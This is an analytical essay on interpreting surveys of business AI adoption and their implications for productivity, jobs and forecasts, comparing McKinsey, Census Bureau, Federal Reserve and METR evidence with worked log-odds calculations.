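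Job cuts meet the conditions much less well. A manager who expects AI to reduce the workforce is often guessing how well a tool will perform, how quickly staff will learn to use it and whether demand will fall. Forecasts of job cuts have been poor, and so have forecasts of retraining, which firms control more directly but may put off. Forecasts of slower hiring have been more accurate, perhaps because a company can leave a post empty without reorganising the work or dismissing anyone. Yotzov and colleagues collected executives' three-year predictions about productivity and employment, which can't be checked until about the end of 2028.

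Forecasters can still use the job predictions if they adjust them. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who reported cuts was about 44% of the share who had predicted them. If the same ratio holds for the 39% who now expect cuts, the share reporting them would rise from 14% to about 17% in 2027. But the ratio comes from a single year, and the New York Fed's ratios for layoffs were lower, at about 8% and 31%.

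## Can the surveys show AI's effect on profits and productivity?

McKinsey also asks respondents what AI has already done for them and their companies, which should be easier to answer than what it will do to next year's workforce. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in 2026, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, and 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's EBIT. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant, a group McKinsey calls "high performers".

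The 80% figure covers only the 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, so it leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot, found it useless and gave up. Respondents ticked the statements that matched their experience, so someone who saves five minutes a week could tick the same statement as someone who saves a day.

### Crediting AI with profit

To work out how much AI added to profit, a respondent needs to know what the company earned and what it would have earned without AI. Company accounts contain only the first figure. Suppose a retailer's EBIT rises from $10 million to $11 million in the year it begins to forecast stock with AI. The extra million may have come from better forecasts, a warm summer or the closure of a rival. A finance chief who credits AI is guessing what profit would have been without it, so the 37% is a share of opinions and not a causal estimate.

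The retailer could measure the forecasts' effect by introducing them in a randomly chosen half of its shops and comparing the two halves. McKinsey's respondents can answer the question without having made any such comparison.

Survey answers about profit can also understate AI's effect on productivity. If every retailer uses AI to cut its costs by 2% and competition forces prices down to match, productivity rises but the retailers' profits don't. The share of respondents reporting a gain in EBIT could therefore stay flat even as AI makes the economy more productive.

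Small gains can also be hard to detect in a company's overall results. Of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Tinkoff and colleagues think companies could turn more of their employees' gains into profit by redesigning how they work. That may be right, but the gap between the 80% and the 37% could also arise because the individual gains are small or people overestimate them.

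### The 92 high performers

The case for redesigning work rests on comparing 92 high performers with the other 1,429 respondents whose organisations used AI. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. High performers were also twice as likely to say senior leaders were committed to AI, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it.

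These practices may not have caused the results. A company that has already made money from AI has good reason to spend more on it. A software company with skilled engineers may find it easier both to redesign its workflows and to profit from AI. Also, the same person rates the practices and the results, so an enthusiast may exaggerate both.

High performers were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact. Such a process might help a company earn more from AI, but it might also only make the respondent more willing to attribute 5% of EBIT to AI. A company with equal gains but no such process might not be classified as a high performer.

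The published percentages imply that about 68 high performers and 357 other organisations had redesigned their workflows. So about 16% of the organisations that redesigned their workflows were high performers, compared with about 2% of those that didn't. The difference is large enough to justify a proper test. McKinsey could start with the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, and check whether companies that redesigned their workflows went on to become high performers. But if 6% of these people work at high performers, that is only about 33 people.

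Numbers this small also make it hard to detect change. McKinsey reports the same share of high performers in both years, but even with random samples of this size, McKinsey couldn't have reliably detected a rise from 5.5% to 6.5%.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Executives in central-bank surveys report much smaller effects. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The British panel recruits by telephone, as the SBU does, and Germany's central bank drew its sample from the business register.

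Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. But 89% said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. If firms without AI all answered "no effect", at most about a sixth of the firms using it had noticed any change in productivity. McKinsey's 37% is more than twice that, but McKinsey asked about profit instead of sales per employee, and about half a year later. Its sample may also lean towards companies that are pleased with AI.

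Official data also show little effect on jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites the Census Bureau's AI supplement for the winter of 2025–26, in which 95.7% reported no effect on total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Sixty-four per cent of the firms using AI said they had changed nothing about the business to use it, so large effects on their productivity would be surprising.

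On average, executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year, compared with 0.29% in total over the previous three years. American executives predicted 2.3%.

These averages depend on how the researchers converted the answers into numbers. Executives chose among five options, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one (over 5%) as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small gain and 12% a large one:

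0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5%

The few firms that expected a loss bring the overall prediction down to 1.4%. About 60% of the predicted gain comes from the 12% of firms in the top group, which has no upper limit. If those firms expected an average of 15%, rather than the assumed 7.5%, the overall prediction would be about 2.3%. The 7.5% figure is a reasonable guess, but the survey provides no way to check it.

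The prediction could be too high or too low. McKinsey's respondents predicted far more job cuts than they later reported, and these executives may also be overestimating AI's effects. Or they may be underestimating them, because they answered before large companies expanded their use of agents in 2026. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the survey every six months and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea, so comparable reports over time should show whether the gains are growing.

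### Perceived and implied gains

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 603 members of The CFO Survey's panel and 145 other financial executives, and used the same people's answers to estimate the gain from AI in two ways. When asked directly, the executives put AI's contribution to labour productivity in 2025 at 1.8% on average.

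The researchers also calculated productivity gains from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI. Revenue per employee rises by roughly the growth in revenue minus the growth in employment, so an executive who says that AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut employment by 0.1% implies a productivity gain of about 0.6%. The gains calculated this way were less than half as large as those the executives reported directly.

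| Source | Gain from AI so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, direct question | 1.8% in 2025 | 3.0% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied by revenue and employment | about 0.8% in high-skill services and finance, and 0.4% in other sectors, in 2025 | more than 2% in high-skill services and finance in 2026 |

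Baslandze and colleagues call the gap a productivity paradox, after the economist Robert Solow's remark in the 1980s that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They think improvements in quality and output have yet to bring in revenue. If so, the implied gains should catch up over the next few years. The executives may instead be overestimating how much AI helps, in which case the gap would persist. Answers from a single year can't separate the two explanations.

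A later summary by the same team (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*) describes the smaller figures as measured gains. The method behind them is more disciplined than asking directly, because executives have to consider sales and staff separately. But the figures still depend on executives' judgement of how much AI changed each, so they don't measure AI's effect as the retailer could by comparing its two groups of shops.

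The two executive surveys also disagree. American executives in *Firm Data on AI* put the gain at less than 0.3% over three years, while those in the CFO survey put it at 1.8% in one year. The Atlanta Fed helped run both, and the main rounds took place within weeks of each other. *Firm Data on AI* capped each firm's answer at 7.5%, which may explain part of the difference. The 1.8% is also a simple average across firms, so a few small companies with large gains could raise it considerably.

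Companies' public statements are no easier to interpret. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though AI's effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Mark Ma reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity.

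### Developers who felt faster

An experiment with software developers shows how inaccurate self-reports can be, even when people describe their own work. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. METR published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

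Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and later models are far more capable. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that AI had reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9%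 increase).

Both figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and in the same METR (2026) update, 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged other developers from joining. The researchers concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but called their data very weak evidence of how much.

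METR's later work also suggests large gains, though none of it repeats the original comparison.

- In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR had some doubts about the size of these answers. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.
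- In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, with a model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how much better the newer model was, but nobody worked without AI.
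- METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times with the method, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

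The 2025 trial shows that people can be wrong by a wide margin about how much AI helps them, but it can't show that those who now say it helps are wrong. Forecasters can't just subtract the trial's error from other surveys' results, because that error came from 16 developers doing one kind of work with tools that few developers still use. Executives are in a worse position than those developers were, because they have to judge AI's effect on other people's work.

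Even accurate reports of individual gains may be weak evidence of gains for the company. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the software company Faros AI. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Developers at such a company could truthfully be among McKinsey's 80% while its finance chief saw no effect on profit.

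### AI use and output by industry

Economists can compare AI use with official data on output instead of asking people to judge AI's effect. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels did this for the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*. They used two measures of AI use from mid-2025 to early 2026: the share of workers in each industry and state who told Gallup they used AI frequently, and the BTOS adoption rate for each industry.

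Real output had grown more since 2020 in state-level industries where more workers reported frequent AI use. Employment had also risen more there, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The pattern for output did not appear when AI use was measured by the BTOS industry rates.

Makridis and colleagues call their findings descriptive, which is appropriate because their output data end in 2024, before the period in which workers reported their AI use. AI use in 2025 can't have caused growth in 2021, although places with heavy use in 2025 may have started using AI earlier. Industries that were already growing may instead have had more money and more reason to adopt AI.

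The study also doesn't isolate the difference between workers' and employers' answers, because the two measures differ in other ways. Gallup's measure covers frequent use and can give banks in New York and Ohio different rates, while the BTOS measure covers any use and gives both the same rate. A BTOS measure with the same detail might have tracked output equally well. The finding does support using detailed measures of how often people use AI rather than a single rate for each industry.

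Gallup's estimates for each combination of state and industry come from small samples. Its February 2026 survey reached 23,717 employees, according to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026). Four surveys of that size, spread over 50 states and about 20 industries, would average fewer than 100 people in each combination, and far fewer in small states. Random errors in such small groups usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern in output.

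An earlier study from the same Bureau shows how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared industries in the top quarter for AI use with the rest, before and after 2021. In the main model, AI was associated with higher productivity, but the results weakened when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. They had only two years of data after 2021, and their measure of AI use counted firms that had tested AI but not put it into production.

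Data on individual firms have the same problem of cause and effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms using AI more broadly also perform better commercially. AI may have helped them, or successful firms may have more money to spend on it.

### The error in a growth estimate

Economists who can't observe AI's effect directly often estimate it with a formula like the OECD's:

gain = share of work done with AI × share of tasks affected × cost saving

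The share of tasks affected is the fraction of all work, measured by cost, that AI could help with. The share of work done with AI is the fraction of that work for which people actually use it. If AI could help with 20% of tasks and saved 15% on each, using it for all of them would produce a 3% gain.

The table shows what happens when a forecaster enters a published adoption rate as the first term.

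| Rate entered | Gain so far | Gain still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (US firms, BTOS, end of 2025) | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 41% (US workers, RPS, November 2025) | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 89% (organisations of McKinsey's respondents, mid-2026) | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The choice of survey affects both the predicted size of the gain and its timing. A forecaster who uses 18% will expect most of the gain to come in the future, while one who uses 89% will conclude that nearly all of it has already happened.

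Official statistics provide a rough check on the highest figure. American labour productivity grew by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to Quality Digest. The difference adds up to about 1.9% over the period. McKinsey's mid-2025 adoption rate of 88% would imply that AI had contributed 2.6%, more than the whole improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI.

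A firm adoption rate is the wrong input for estimating the gain from AI because it counts all of a firm's work as soon as anyone there uses AI. Suppose a company has 100 employees on equal pay, and ten of them use AI for half of the tasks it could help with. AI is then involved in 5% of the relevant work. If using AI for all of that work would bring a 3% gain, the company's actual gain is 0.15%. An adoption rate counts the company as 100% and gives the full 3%, which is twenty times too much. Weighting by employment doesn't solve this, because it still counts the 90 people who never use AI.

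The share of workers using AI is closer to the right input for the formula, since it excludes those 90 people. But using it assumes that the other ten use AI for everything it could help with, so the estimated gain for this company would still be twice the true figure.

The right input is the cost-weighted share of the affected work that people do with AI. Surveys that ask about individual tasks, like the St. Louis Fed's, come closest to measuring it. Economists can also skip the first two terms and ask workers how much time AI saves them. Using survey rounds from early 2025, the St. Louis Fed team estimated that AI saved 1.6% of all US work hours, according to Quality Digest. In a standard model of production, this implied that labour productivity had risen by up to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT.

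That is close to the 1.2% in the table, but only by coincidence, because the two calculations use different assumptions about how much work AI affects and how much it saves. The time-savings estimate is better structured because it counts people who don't use AI as saving nothing and gives heavy users more weight. But it relies on workers' own reports of the time they saved, the kind of report that METR's developers got wrong. Workers may also spend some of the saved time on leisure instead of producing more.

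Better adoption data would not resolve most of the disagreement about AI and growth. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and one by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, or about 16% in total. If AI can help with 20% of tasks and saves 15% on each, Acemoglu's figure corresponds to people using it for 22% of the work it could help with. Under the same assumptions, even universal use would raise productivity by only 3%. To reach 16%, AI would have to help with many more tasks or save much more on each, and adoption surveys don't measure either of these.

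## How much weight should a forecaster give each source?

A forecaster who wants one adoption rate usually finds several, each with its own errors. On the log-odds scale the errors add up:

reported log-odds = true log-odds + selection + wording + noise

The true log-odds are for the population and definition of adoption in the forecast, such as all US firms and use of AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The selection term is the natural logarithm of *r* in the selection formula, so it is about 0.7 if AI users are twice as likely as non-users to answer. The wording term is the shift caused by asking about something broader or narrower than the forecast requires. Noise is random sampling error, and it is the only one of these errors that shrinks as the sample grows.

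The forecaster first subtracts a best guess of the selection and wording terms, then weights each source by how uncertain the result still is:

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + bias variance)

The sampling variance is the square of the sampling error, and the bias variance is the square of the typical error in the forecaster's guess about bias. The table gives worked examples for an industry survey and an official survey, with all errors in log-odds.

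| | Sampling error | Bias uncertainty | Total variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry survey | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.256 | 3.9 |
| Official survey | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 24.8 |

The sampling errors are realistic. On the log-odds scale, a rate of 89% among 1,719 respondents has a standard error of about 0.08, and a single BTOS round has one of about 0.02. The bias figures are assumptions. An uncertainty of 0.5 means that a typical mistake about bias multiplies or divides the odds by 1.65, and an uncertainty of 0.2 means a factor of 1.22.

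On these assumptions, the industry survey gets about a sixth of the official survey's weight. Doubling its sample would raise its weight by only about 1%, because nearly all its variance comes from uncertainty about its bias. Halving that uncertainty would nearly quadruple the weight. A consultancy could therefore make its survey far more useful to forecasters by explaining how it recruits respondents than by enlarging the sample.

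If the official survey gives 40% and the industry survey gives 60% after correction, the simple average is 50%. The weighted average of the log-odds corresponds to about 43%, because it gives the official survey more weight.

### Choosing the bias figures

A bias uncertainty of 0.5 is too low for many industry surveys. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. In May 2026, McKinsey's figure of 89% and the Census Bureau's 20.6% differed by 3.4 in log-odds. Anyone using McKinsey's figure to estimate the share of US firms using AI would have to subtract a correction of about that size, and nobody knows the correction to within 0.5. With an uncertainty of 1.5, the industry survey's weight drops to less than 2% of the official survey's.

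Official surveys can also deserve a larger bias figure, and therefore less weight, depending on what is being forecast. If a forecaster wants a US rate under Eurostat's definition, the BTOS question doesn't match. The St. Louis Fed projection of 34% is 0.9 higher in log-odds than the rate the Bureau found under its new wording. If the forecaster raises the bias uncertainty for BTOS to 0.5 because of that gap, the two surveys in the table get almost equal weight.

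Benaich warns that percentages from different populations cannot be averaged into a global adoption rate, which is true of the published figures. The model applies only after the forecaster converts each figure into an estimate of the same quantity. If that conversion is mostly guesswork, the source should get almost no weight.

The model also assumes that the sources' errors are unrelated. Five industry surveys with independent biases would together have a weight of 19.5, not far below the official survey's. But if all five over-represent enthusiastic companies to the same degree, their average has a weight of only 4.0, barely more than one of them alone. Consultancies recruit similar people and ask similar questions, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

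### When a trend survives a biased level

If selection and wording stay the same from one year to the next, they cancel when a forecaster subtracts the first result from the second:

change in reported log-odds = change in true log-odds + change in noise

In practice, survey biases change over time. If each survey's bias can shift by about 0.1 in a year, the industry survey gets nearly half as much weight as the official survey in a forecast of growth, compared with a sixth in a forecast of the level of adoption. Sample size also matters much more, since doubling the industry sample would raise that survey's weight by about 40%.

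The share of organisations using AI in McKinsey's surveys rose from 88% in 2025 to 89% in 2026, but this change could be noise. With about 2,000 respondents in 2025 and 1,719 in 2026, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point. Two random samples from an unchanged population would differ by at least one point about a third of the time.

Even a precise measurement of that change would be hard to interpret so close to saturation, because its size in log-odds depends on the maximum possible adoption rate, which forecasters can't infer from the headline rate. The rise is 0.10 if every organisation could eventually use AI, but about 0.30 among the remaining respondents if 8% would always say no.

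The share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI rose from 38% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues had 1,753 answers in the first year and 1,521 in the second, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points. If the true share had not changed, a gap of six points or more would occur by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. McKinsey's country weights make the standard error somewhat larger, but it would have to be nearly 80% larger for the change to fall within the usual margin of error.

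A change in the sample could still explain the rise, though a change in company size alone could not. Large organisations are more likely to be scaling AI (54%, against a third of smaller ones), but their share of respondents would have had to grow by nearly 30 percentage points to lift the total by six points. A shift towards more enthusiastic respondents is harder to rule out. It could produce the whole rise if organisations that were scaling AI became 28% more likely to respond, relative to other AI users.

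Respondents may also have changed what they mean by "scaling," even though McKinsey kept the word. A company with chatbots in every office might have called that scaling in 2025 but considered it routine a year later. That change would make the survey understate growth, although pressure to look advanced would make it overstate growth.

Assuming that the industry survey's bias drifts by 0.1 log-odds a year may be too low, since McKinsey's adoption rate fell by 0.24 log-odds in 2022 under an unchanged definition. If the bias can drift by 0.2 a year, the industry survey's weight in estimating growth falls to about a fifth of the official survey's.

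### A one-year forecast of the Census rate

BTOS has the best data for a worked forecast, with 24 rounds between the question change in November 2025 and the switch to "Super Intelligence". In Kent Applied's copy of the Census series, the rate rose from 17.3% in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026.

These figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's downloadable files, and a forecaster should check them there before relying on a copy. One copied figure, 19.8% for the two weeks to 19 April, can be checked against the Bureau's own article, which gives the same figure for the collection period ending 3 May. The dates differ because businesses answer in the two weeks after the period they describe, as the notes on Willison's chart confirm. Someone who looked up the May dates in the copied series would find 19.5% and might wrongly suspect an error.

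The rate rose by 7.3 points in 46 weeks, or about 8.3 points a year. If it kept rising at that pace, it would be about 33% in early October 2027.

The log-odds rose from −1.56 to −1.12, or about 0.50 a year. Adding another 0.50 gives:

−1.12 + 0.50 = −0.62, which corresponds to about 35%

The two methods differ by only two points after a year, but after three years they would give 49% and 60%. Fitting a line to the log-odds of all 24 rounds, which reduces the influence of the first and last, gives the same annual growth and a forecast of 34%.

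Growth was not constant, however. The table shows this with six-round averages.

| Six rounds ending | Average rate | Growth since the previous six rounds, in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 0.30 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 0.51 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 0.64 |

The slowest of these rates would give 31% in October 2027, and the fastest 38%. The acceleration may be real, but the last six rounds came from a new yearly sample of businesses, which could explain part of it. Without another year of data, 0.50 is a reasonable central estimate, with a typical error of perhaps 0.15.

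The new wording adds further uncertainty. In the first two rounds that asked about "Super Intelligence", any shift seems to have been smaller than one percentage point, or about 0.05 in log-odds. Doubling that to 0.10 allows for businesses coming to read the question differently over the year. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.18

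The last term is the noise in the starting rate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the rate has an 80% chance of being between about 30% and 41%. Without the allowance for wording, the range would be only slightly narrower, at 31% to 40%, because uncertainty about growth is larger.

This range does not cover another rewrite of the question. The Bureau has reworded it twice in a year, and the first change raised the log-odds by more than half a unit. A shift of 0.5 would raise the central forecast of 35% to 47% or lower it to 25%. Treating a rewrite as a separate scenario with its own probability is better than widening the main range, because a forecaster who learns of a new question can then drop the old forecast at once.

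### Questions that resolve on a survey

Forecasting platforms and expert panels often use a published survey to decide which forecasts were right. This gives a question a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict the survey's results as well as actual adoption.

Suppose that in September 2025 a forecasting platform had asked whether the BTOS rate would pass 15% by the end of the year. At the previous year's pace, the rate would have reached about 11%. But the survey's new question produced a rate of 17.3% in November, so anyone who answered "no" based on a correct forecast of the spread of AI would have been wrong. A probability for this kind of outcome combines a prediction about companies with a prediction about what the Census Bureau will ask them, and a reader who sees only the probability can't separate the two.

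Good question writers try to limit disputes over revised data. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* asked about Ramp's index for April 2026, and specified that the answer would be the rate "as first reported". Ramp changed its method in June, which altered its figures for April. Without the clause, forecasters could have argued over which version of the overall rate counted. But the clause also means that the correct answer may be a figure Ramp no longer considers the best estimate.

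In its last published distribution, the crowd gave a 56% chance that the rate would be between 45% and 55%. The index was 46.6% when Kharazian wrote about how the Census Bureau had changed its wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more flexible rule for its question about work hours assisted by generative AI, which is part of the monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute can have a group of experts choose a similar study in place of the St. Louis Fed's. The question can then still be resolved if the Fed's study ends, but another study could give a very different figure. Estimates based on the RPS alone have ranged from 1% to 7% of work hours.

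The experts' median forecast for the share of US work hours assisted by AI rises from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The median is between 20% and 25% on *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market copied from the experts' question. Traders put a 20% chance on "Other", which presumably means more than half of all work hours.

Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are much harder to interpret because their titles don't name a survey. In Metaculus' *What percentage of businesses are using AI*, ten forecasters estimated that 63.5% of businesses would use AI in five or more business functions in 2029. That is plausible starting from McKinsey's survey, where 56% of respondents already report AI use in three or more functions. But the Census Bureau's figures make it look far-fetched, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* implies that only about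 8% of American firms used AI in four or more functions in the winter of 2025–26. To reach 63.5% by the end of 2029, the log-odds of adoption would have to grow by more than 0.7 a year, well above the recent pace.

The choice of survey also affects forecasts of daily use, though less. Twelve forecasters in Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* expected 71.4% in 2029. In Gallup's survey, daily use grew from 8% to 15% in the year to mid-2026, an increase of about 0.7 in log-odds. Continuing at that pace to the end of 2029 would bring it to about 68%, close to the forecast. Starting from NORC's 23% for November 2025, the same pace would give about 84%.

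The most fragile question is what share of business leaders will call their companies "mature" in deploying AI in 2029. In McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace*, 1% of leaders did so, meaning that AI was fully part of workflows and drove substantial business results. In Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), three people forecast 75.4%. Going from 1% to 75% in about four years would take growth of 1.4 a year in log-odds, nearly three times the recent pace of adoption. Surveyors could produce such a jump by dropping McKinsey's definition and letting respondents decide what "mature" means. With only three forecasters, the 75.4% deserves very little weight whatever definition the survey uses.

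### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). He also scored the forecasts he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

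Revenue was one of the clearest misses. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of the year may have been too high.

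Adoption surveys would probably have made the revenue forecasts worse. Ramp's adoption rate grew by 28% in the year to September 2026, and McKinsey's rose by one point. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so its growth was far larger. Most of that growth must have come from customers spending more, which an adoption rate does not measure.

Surveys of spending plans correctly indicated growth but not how large it would be. McKinsey's *Superagency* report found that 92% of companies planned to increase their AI investments over three years, which is equally consistent with revenue growing by half or tenfold. Measures of the depth of adoption would have been more useful. Median spending per employee among Ramp's AI customers rose by 38% between the figures published in June and September 2026, but those data came too late for forecasts made in 2025.

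Survey evidence could have improved the forecast for the share of work hours. Todd reports that the share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, while most forecasters expected 4%. It had already been about 4.1% in November 2024, so the experts' median implied no growth. BTOS adoption was growing by 0.56 a year in log-odds when the Bureau stopped using its old question. A forecaster who had applied even 0.5 a year to the 4.1% would have predicted about 6.6%, which is 0.9 points too high, whereas the 4% forecast was 1.7 points too low.

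The same comparison casts doubt on the panel's later forecasts. The share actually grew from 4.1% to 5.7% in one year, or about 0.35 in log-odds. Two more years at that pace would bring it to 11% at the end of 2027, and a pace of 0.5 a year would bring it to 14%. Todd's forecast of 12% falls between these, while the experts' forecast of 8% would require growth to slow to about 0.18 a year. One year of growth in one survey is weak evidence, but it is a better basis for a forecast than assuming that the share will barely change.

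Todd attributes some of his early errors to thinking in percentage points. He says he had not fully appreciated that on a steady exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. The two rises are 0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds, so a forecaster who used that scale would have avoided most of the mistake.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic growth by late 2026, and Todd considers them right so far. Official survey evidence would have supported their forecast. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased their total employment over six months and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later, when firms were much more likely to use AI, the combined share reporting a change had fallen from 5.4% to 4.3%.

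Todd's title is too sweeping, because some forecasts for 2025 were nearly right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points, but were fairly close on most of the others. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was lower, at 32%, even though it was for a year later. Different groups of forecasters evidently made different mistakes, so adding a fixed correction for pessimism to every forecast would be unwise.

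### Evidence that only industry surveys collect

The weighting model gives little weight to industry surveys when an official survey measures the same thing. For some subjects no official figure exists, and the alternative to an industry survey is the forecaster's own guess.

AI agents are the best example. The regular BTOS questions cover only AI use in general, while McKinsey reports that 40% of large organisations were scaling agents in at least one function in 2026. Suppose that before seeing this, a forecaster would have guessed 25%, with a typical error of 1.0 in log-odds (an 80% range from about 8% to 55%). If the survey has a sampling error of 0.08 and a bias uncertainty of 0.5 on the same scale, combining it with the guess gives about 37%, with an 80% range from 24% to 51%. A source that gets a sixth of the weight of an official survey can still cut the typical error by more than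 half when no other source is available. A forecaster who thinks McKinsey's respondents are keener on agents than most large companies should lower the 40% before combining it with the guess.

The change over time is more informative. In Tinkoff and colleagues' figures, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose by 13 points in a year, which is nearly five times the standard error if the 2025 sample was about the same size. The share not using agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the change was among companies that had already started using them. At smaller organisations, the share scaling agents stayed at 22%, but with 1,035 respondents the survey could easily have missed a real rise of two or three points.

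McKinsey also asked about consequences of AI use that may take years to appear in official statistics. Among organisations using AI, 32% had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies. One in five had limited their AI use because of operating costs. An investor in software companies could reasonably act on the first finding before any statistical office measures it, although the figure doesn't distinguish organisations that decided against one purchase from those that decided against fifty.

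A forecaster should give early evidence of this kind less weight as better sources appear. If the Census Bureau added a question about agents, for example, the forecaster could compare its figure for large firms with McKinsey's and use the difference to correct earlier McKinsey results.

### Matching sources to questions

The RPS tracker is the best regular source on depth of use. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes its quarterly series on the share of workers using generative AI and the share of work hours in which they use it. Both series are free to download, and the share of work hours is much closer to what an economic model needs. The tracker's weaknesses are its opt-in sample and its reliance on workers' estimates of their own time, so Gallup's measure of daily use is a good check on the direction of its trends.

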